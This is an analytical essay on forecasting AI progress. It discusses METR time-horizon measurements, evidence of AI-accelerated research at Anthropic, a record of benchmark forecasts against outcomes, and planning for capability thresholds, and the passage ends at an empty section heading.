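METR's time horizon avoids percentages, so it doesn't flatten as scores approach 100%. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the group recorded how long skilled people took to complete a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. The human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The analysis assumes that

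P = σ(k·log(h/t))

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. A horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that the model can work for an hour, or that it reliably completes one-hour tasks. It fails half of them.

The horizon of the best models released from 2019 to 2025 doubled about every seven months. This growth seemed unusually regular for a trend that covered several generations of training recipes.

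In January 2026 METR revised its measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes an increase from 170 to 228 tasks, with the number that take people eight hours or more rising from 14 to 31. METR also corrected confusing tasks and moved to different testing software, which had only a small effect. The estimates for the same models changed considerably:

| Model | Original horizon, in minutes | Revised horizon, in minutes | Revised 95% interval |
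|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

With METR's new tasks, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster even though the models were the same. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which changed the trend as well as the individual estimates. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old results for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

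A forecaster now had several defensible trends to choose from. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they give very different horizons a year later:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 92 hours |

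The longest and shortest forecasts differ almost fivefold, before accounting for uncertainty in the starting value. After a trend break, recent data are more relevant but scarcer. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used the faster recent trend but also plotted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year. Such a slowdown would fit Epoch AI's earlier warning that progress might slow once reinforcement learning compute could no longer grow faster than total compute.

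### Whether equal steps are equally hard

Even a straight line on METR's chart might not represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR had assumed.

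Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised figures, the best models made most of the easier gains between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Reasoning models arrived during the same period. Some of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may therefore come from the tasks, but this can't explain why progress also sped up on the capabilities index and the mathematics benchmarks.

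Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, each extra unit represents the same increase. An extra benchmark point or a doubling of the time horizon need not represent the same increase in capability each time.

Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some index. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the ranking the same but changes steady progress into acceleration. We can't tell from the ranking which scale is right, so any claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the scale used.

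This objection is serious for broad statements about the pace of AI, but less so for forecasts of a particular score. An index can be useful for predicting when models will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, whatever its units mean, as long as its relationship to the benchmark is stable.

### Models that outgrow the tests

By early 2026 the leading models could complete most of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the two and a half months between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the four trends in the table would have taken the horizon from 5.3 hours to between 7 and 10. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was above all four projections, but its interval included them all, so it barely helps to choose between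 the trends.

The problem arises when a model solves most of the longest tasks in the set. Its 50% horizon is then longer than any task METR has tested, so METR has to extend the fitted curve to estimate it. Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of success in METR's data fall by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length. At that rate, a model that solves 80% of tasks that take people eight hours would have a horizon of about 154 hours, while one that solves 70% would have a horizon of about 49 hours. With 31 long tasks, the two success rates differ by only about three tasks.

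The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each new task is expensive, and models may improve faster than METR can add tasks. The record also doesn't cover every model. METR writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

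A further METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

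Longer tasks leave models room to improve, but when the tasks are open-ended, people have to judge the results and may disagree. A forecaster can still extend the trend on checkable tasks, the kind that reasoning benchmarks contain. That trend is a poor guide to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where reinforcement learning lacks a quick and reliable signal.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

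The best-documented recent trend break is at Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview about 15 of its staff from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of the change came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included models that the company had not released. It compared the trend since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results:

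| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about benchmark difficulty. Changing the assumption about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which would hardly count as a trend break, to 2.9 times. METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

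The figure for all developers is lower. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so scores for its newest models are less certain.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed it. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to rely heavily on its judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

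### A jump or a lasting change

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend for some time. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. In one scenario, it jumps by 8 points and then continues at the old rate. In the other, it doesn't jump, but its rate doubles to 30 points a year.

| Months after the change | Gain with a jump of 8 points | Gain with a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
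| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 15 |
| 12 | 23 | 30 |
| 24 | 38 | 60 |

After six months, the totals in the scenarios are almost equal. Scores from within those six months would help distinguish the scenarios, but a developer releases few models in that time and each score has a margin of error. After two years, the forecasts differ by 22 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the capabilities index.

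The assessment's conclusion would have been weaker if it had used only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, its larger class of model, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

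A combination of the two scenarios is also possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well, though the slope varied with the models included. dprkay also suggests that the apparent break may be partly noise, and that people may create new benchmarks in response to model progress in a way that tends to produce straight lines.

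Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, includes a comment on METR's findings that separates the capabilities index by developer. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

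This fits the lower estimate for all developers, since OpenAI's line was already steep before October 2025. It also partly agrees with METR, which thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about 2026. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring may have contributed, and one Anthropic researcher thought it was probably the biggest contributor.

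For a forecaster, the explanation matters more than the exact multiple. If Anthropic was catching up, its new trend line might stay straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up the research, each new model could help produce the next one sooner, and forecasts based on even the new line would be too low.

### When AI helps to change the recipe

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's result would imply for the research itself. Progress depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers", improvements in methods that get more from the same compute. Write c for the annual contribution of growing compute and s for the contribution of better methods, both measured in orders of magnitude. The overall pace is s + c. If it doubles while c stays the same, the new contribution of better methods is

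s′ = 2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

Dividing by s gives a speed-up of 2 + c/s. Better methods would have to arrive three times as fast if compute and methods originally contributed equally, and 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as methods. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody is sure how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers' work would have to speed up even more, because testing ideas also takes compute. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute. With the same compute, doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggests a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic staff reported a similar average speed-up, about 12 times, in informal polls, but METR treated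 the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also takes the doubling and its cause as given.

According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they now try far more of them. Many changes to a recipe may therefore have gone untested in earlier years.

Most compute multipliers are changes of recipe, so a curve fitted to one recipe now stays useful for less time. If a developer used to replace its recipe every nine months, and discoveries now arrive three times as fast, the same amount of change takes three months. The curve may still predict the old recipe's results perfectly, but the developer will no longer be using that recipe.

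Some recipe changes are easy to account for. If a change doubles the value of each GPU-hour, a forecaster who knows the multiplier can keep the old curve and count every hour as two. In the invented run with a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.60, this change lowers the midpoint to 2,000 hours and raises the pass rate at 8,000 hours from 0.50 to 0.54, which the old recipe would have reached at 16,000 hours.

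That adjustment fails when a change raises the ceiling, because no amount of extra compute would bring the old recipe to the new ceiling. The precision fix in the Meta study raised the ceiling for one recipe. Forecasters would need to predict which improvements researchers will find and which of those will affect the ceiling, and a fitted curve contains no information about either.

Trends by date are more reliable through ordinary changes of recipe, because their slope already includes past improvements. They fail when the rate of improvement changes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, less than three months earlier, the probability of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates imply was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. That model was designed to include AI-assisted research, so allowing for acceleration was not enough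 to predict its timing.

The acceleration could also fade. Faster coding doesn't shorten a long training run, and more experiments compete for the same processors. dprkay points out that reinforcement learning may already use so large a share of training compute that the share can't double again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details outsiders would need to judge this for themselves.

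## What forecasters predicted for mathematics and coding, and what happened

The forecast of under 4% is one of many dated predictions that we can now check. Nearly all of them predict the best result any model will reach by a given date, without specifying a training recipe. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, and several have been wrong in both directions.

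### The record

Most of the evidence comes from three surveys. The oldest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts on subjects from nuclear war to AI benchmarks. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions.

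Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores and other outcomes for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later analysed their answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results.

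Some individual forecasters have also checked their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) helped write AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a wide range of forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of the LEAP panel.

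| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Quantity and target date | Best result known at the time | Central forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Around the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Apollo Research | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% (best of 2025) |
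| AI 2027 | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| LEAP experts | June–November 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | Over 32% in OpenAI's own test | 75% | 87% by June 2026, 94% by September |
| LEAP public | June–November 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | Over 32% in OpenAI's own test | 50% | As above |
| Todd | August 2025 or soon after | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Over 32% in OpenAI's own test | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
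| LEAP experts | November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts | November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | About 7% | 33% | At least 33%, within weeks |
| Cotra | January 2026 | METR's 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 5 hours | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February 2026 |

### One year ahead

The AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath was less than a point from the result, but many of the forecasters had help from a result announced while the survey was open. OpenAI's o3 raised the best known score from 2% to 24%, so a forecast of 40% meant predicting a rise of 38 points before the announcement but only 16 after it. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Because the median mixes answers from before and after the announcement, we can't use it to judge how well people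 would have done without the news.

On SWE-bench Verified, the same group's median forecast was a 16-point gain over o3's record of 71.7%. The actual gain was 9 points, so the forecast was 7 points too high. Predicting no progress would have been only slightly worse, at 9 points too low.

People who forecast high scores argued, sensibly, that coding tasks suit reasoning models, that developers work hard on this particular benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the forecasts had been too high. It estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed, too few to keep scores near 80%, and in its own tests at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 2026, which confirms that flawed problems did not cause the shortfall.

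Apollo Research and AI 2027 also forecast too high a score on this benchmark. AI 2027 predicted that the score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, but it rose 2.5. The best score passed 90% during 2026, so forecasts of 87% or 88% for the turn of the year were probably only months early.

Forecasts for the survey's other benchmarks were not consistently too optimistic. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Some respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, and others judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. A few people predicted more than 1.82, which is higher than the best possible average over the benchmark's seven tasks.

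A smaller group was much too optimistic about FrontierMath. Early in 2025, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, with a 50% interval from 52% to 78.5%. The actual best performance was 40.7%, well below that interval. Metaculus later showed an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters, but people who forecast late in the year could already see most of that year's results.

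### FrontierMath and the expert panel

The median expert on the LEAP panel expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of at least 90%. Claude Fable 5 passed the median forecast in June 2026 with a score of 87%.

Todd gives a score of 94% for September 2026 without saying which tiers it covers. It probably covers Tiers 1–3, because Murphy and colleagues' definition of saturation refers to those tiers and Todd compares the score with forecasts from the same panel. The score also doesn't match the known results on Tier 4, where OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. No single run on Tier 4's 41 private problems could produce 94%, since 38 correct answers would give 92.7% and 39 would give 95.1%. On the 285 private problems of Tiers 1–3, 268 correct answers would give 94%.

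If so, the forecast and the outcome come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 in June 2026. Some of the rise comes from those corrections, so the panel misjudged the models by somewhat less than the table suggests. The error was still large, since the models took about one year to reach what the panel had forecast for more than five years ahead.

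Mathematicians had also expected AI to take a long time to solve the hardest problems. henry (2026) recalls in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Terence Tao thought the top tier of the original FrontierMath benchmark might remain unsolved for several years. When Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and all the models together had solved three problems, partly by relying on unjustified assumptions. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

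By September 2026, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

The share of problems solved at least once is usually higher than the best score, because it combines successes from different models and attempts and so includes problems that no model solves reliably. At the end of 2025, 87% of SWE-bench Verified problems had been solved at least once, while the best score was 80.9%. This measure gives forecasters a rough idea of which problems models are becoming able to solve, but it has the same weaknesses as pass@k.

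### Two figures for LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's fourth survey, held from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked for predictions of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

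The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the article, so these percentages are noisy. At a score of 33%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 12 points. At the time of the question, the top four models had each solved one problem (7%), and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), so the best score rose fivefold while the number of problems that any model had solved rose from three to five.

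Todd, whose own forecast was 23% for the end of 2026, says that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. That figure and 33% could both be right, since the benchmark's operators keep adding new problem sets, and a model that solved 8 of 15 problems would score 53%. But 53% is also what the best model scored on medium-difficulty problems when the benchmark first appeared, when no model had solved a hard one. Todd doesn't name the model or the set, so 33% is the safer figure. The Forecasting Research Institute treats 33% as a minimum, because a higher score on another set would count. Either figure is more than double the median forecast for 2026.

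### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The participants in the 2022 tournament had thought this very unlikely, and they had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
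| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single event with a forecast probability of 2.3% is weak evidence that the forecasters were biased. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because anyone who in 2022 did not expect language models to improve rapidly would have been wrong on all four. The participants did not underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how fast carbon capture would grow.

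After the result, some people argued online that METR's time horizon had made it predictable. One version of the argument runs as follows:

1. o3 could complete software tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% reliability.
2. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier, and laboratories were perhaps six months ahead of their public models, which makes nine months of progress.
3. Horizons were doubling about every four months, and mathematics was probably a little faster, at three months.
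4. Three doublings take 20 minutes to 160.
5. Contestants have nine hours for six problems, or 90 minutes each, so a model with a horizon of 160 minutes had a good chance of gold.

The obvious objection is that the author chose these numbers when the answer was already known. Small changes to steps 2 and 3 reverse the conclusion:

| Doubling time | Horizon after 3 months | Horizon after 9 months |
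|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 4 months | 34 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 7 months | 27 minutes | 49 minutes |

Only two of the six combinations pass 90 minutes, and both depend on the assumed six-month lead over public models. The cut-off for gold was 35 of 42 points, or five complete solutions out of six. Even a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would get at least five right only about 66% of the time.

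A critic in the same discussion used the method to predict failure. In May 2025, Google's Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. In METR's software data, a model's 50% horizon is roughly four times its 80% horizon, so raising Deep Think's reliability from 50% to 80% on problems of the same length would take two doublings of the horizon, or six months, and only two months remained.

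The person who made the Olympiad argument then accepted a challenge to apply the same method to a future result. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score was then 45%, and the calculation suggested more than 80% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports 72.6%. The forecast was respectable, though too high, and it is better evidence about the method than the Olympiad argument because nobody knew the result when the forecast was made.

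One participant reported using METR's research to predict the gold medal in advance, but didn't point to a dated forecast. METR published the time horizon method only in March 2025, so it could have made the medal predictable at most a few months ahead. It doesn't help explain what the tournament's participants should have foreseen in 2022.

Forecasts for research mathematics were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, expecting a wide gap between hard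 problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Some gap remains, as GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer test that requires computer-checked proofs of open questions.

### Forecasters who erred in both directions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought a jump in AI ability that year was plausible because developers were steeply increasing reinforcement learning and programs can easily check software tasks. He writes in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that such a jump might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, a nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified and 75–80% on Cybench.

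By August the horizon was a little over two hours. It had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. A one-off improvement with o3 could explain most of the difference. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only modestly faster than before, forecast doublings of about 170 days for the next two years, and lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

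Much of what Greenblatt had thought plausible did happen, but later. The best Cybench score was 82% by the end of the year, and in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every 170 days from METR's revised figure for GPT-5 would have given about 7.5 hours by then. That is within the wide margin of error for Opus 4.6, so the forecast had not clearly failed, but it had been revised just before progress sped up.

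Cotra made a similar forecast from later data. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40, because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach 24 hours, and even in METR's slowest trend the horizon doubles about every six and a half months.

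Besides that one noisy estimate, Cotra relied on results from individual tasks. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By early March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Cotra had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but forecasting well one year did little to prevent a poor forecast the next.

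Most LEAP forecasters also underestimated METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Todd reports that they expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that models reached that in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a later survey of the panel, which asked for new forecasts of the time horizon and, for the first time, repeated a question from the first wave.

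Progress was at first slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change the scenario placed ten months ahead would take about fifteen. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions, since a simple average already gave 75% in February. It also depends on which version of a forecast they grade. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the project's intended curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its published graph, which contained an error.

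By November, AI's contribution to research was ahead of the forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level AI 2027 had predicted for five months later. Their most aggressive model had given this acceleration a probability of less than 4%. AI 2027 had overestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise but underestimated how soon AI would speed up research, so changing the scenario's overall pace would not have corrected both errors.

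### Why the forecasts missed

Asking a different kind of expert would have improved the forecasts little. In the LEAP surveys, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected even less.

Choosing people who already followed AI closely and expected rapid progress would have helped more, at least on FrontierMath. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and the group predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most LEAP forecasts, so the typical LEAP panelist, who had at least six more months of evidence, expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest group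 had expected at the end of 2025. Within the AI Digest survey, however, people with shorter timelines made bolder benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate overall than the rest.

Forecast length can't be the main reason some forecasts were less accurate than others, although long forecasts are harder and the errors for 2022–2025 and for 2030 were large. The AI Digest forecasts and the LEAP forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 were all made about a year ahead, but the AI Digest forecasts were mostly close and the LEAP forecast was too low by more than half. Cotra's forecast covered less than a year.

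A more convincing explanation is that forecasters gave too much weight to an older trend. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the older rate and the faster one. Greenblatt's 170 days is almost exactly halfway between 135 and 210 days. The fast trend would have given about 92 hours one year after Opus 4.5, and Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was closer to the slow trend.

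Compromising was reasonable because it limits the error whether a jump turns out to be temporary or lasting, which a forecaster can't tell in advance. Todd, Greenblatt and Cotra were all unsure about the same change of pace, so their errors have a common source and are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If progress had slowed in 2026, the same compromises would have looked too optimistic.

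Todd also blames a habit of reading scores on a linear scale. If a model improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% may take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but someone reading the scores linearly would expect that much progress to take the model from 10% to only 12%. The odds of success support Todd's view, since they roughly double from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% but rise by only about a fifth from 10% to 12%.

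FrontierMath allows a rough test. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 had extended that year's gain for one more year, either in percentage points or in the logarithm of the odds:

| Score used for the end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2026, in points | Forecast for the end of 2026, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 57% | 60% |

The better scale helps when the starting score is very low, but the choice of starting score matters more. The possible starting scores are separated by a single announcement in December 2024. With o3 included, both methods would have missed the 94% by more than 30 points, and the correction of the benchmark probably explains only part of that miss. A linear scale doesn't explain Todd's 32% forecast either. The forecast only matched what OpenAI had already reported for o3-mini, so it implied almost no further progress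 on any scale.

The announcement of o3 also shows how much information outsiders lacked. Wildeford, who came 14th in the AI Digest survey, writes in *GPT-5* that o3's December results were well beyond what people had anticipated. The highest public score on FrontierMath rose by 22 points in one day, more than in the entire following year. Someone at OpenAI who knew the result beforehand could have made a much better forecast using the same method.

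Company leaders do have such information, and their predictions have held up fairly well. Todd suggests that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That rule comes from looking back at a period of fast progress, and leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so it may work less well in future. The revision by Lifland and colleagues is a clearer example of internal information influencing a forecast. They moved their forecast of AI that can replace human researchers to 2027, and the biggest reason was an assessment by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data.

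## Planning when a forecast may miss a jump

Most people who plan for more capable AI can't see a laboratory's unpublished results, and they can't wait for forecasting to improve. Developers must decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities and when to have safeguards ready. Governments must decide which models to regulate and how long a developer should wait before using a new one. Other organisations must decide when to buy new tools or retrain their staff. For all of them, the expected score matters less than the chance that a model will pass some level of capability before they are ready.

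### Two ways to cross a threshold

Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model's pass rate on some test reaches 0.60. A curve fitted to the early part of a training run predicts 0.54 for the finished model, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold is two standard deviations above the forecast, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching it is about 2%.

That figure assumes a fixed recipe. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the developer changes the recipe before training ends, and that the change would lift the expected score to 0.64. A jump of ten points is large but not far-fetched, since the precision fix in the Meta study raised one recipe's ceiling by nine. With the change, the chance of crossing is about 91%, so the total is

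0.90 × 0.023 + 0.10 × 0.909 ≈ 0.11

The chance of crossing is now about 11%, and most of it comes from the possible change of recipe. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%:

| Chance of the recipe change | Total chance of crossing | Share of the total due to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 45% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 68% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 82% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 91% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 94% |

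A more accurate curve would barely lower the total probability of a crossing. Halving the standard deviation to 0.015 makes a crossing under the old recipe almost impossible, but the total only falls from 11.1% to 10.0%.

Whether to act also depends on the costs. If preparing early costs a twentieth as much as being caught unprepared, it is worth doing when the chance of crossing exceeds 5%. The developer should then prepare if the recipe change has more than about a 3% chance. Nobody can estimate such a probability finely enough to distinguish 2% from 5%, so when preparation is this cheap, a planner who takes recipe changes seriously at all will usually want to prepare.

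One rough way to estimate the probability is from how often big changes arrive. If they come at random, once every nine months on average, the chance of at least one in the next month is about 10%. If AI-assisted research brings them every three months, that chance is 28%, and the total chance of crossing rises to 27%. The developer can estimate this better than a regulator can, because it decides whether to change the recipe and only has to guess how much the change will help.

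### Safety margins and test schedules

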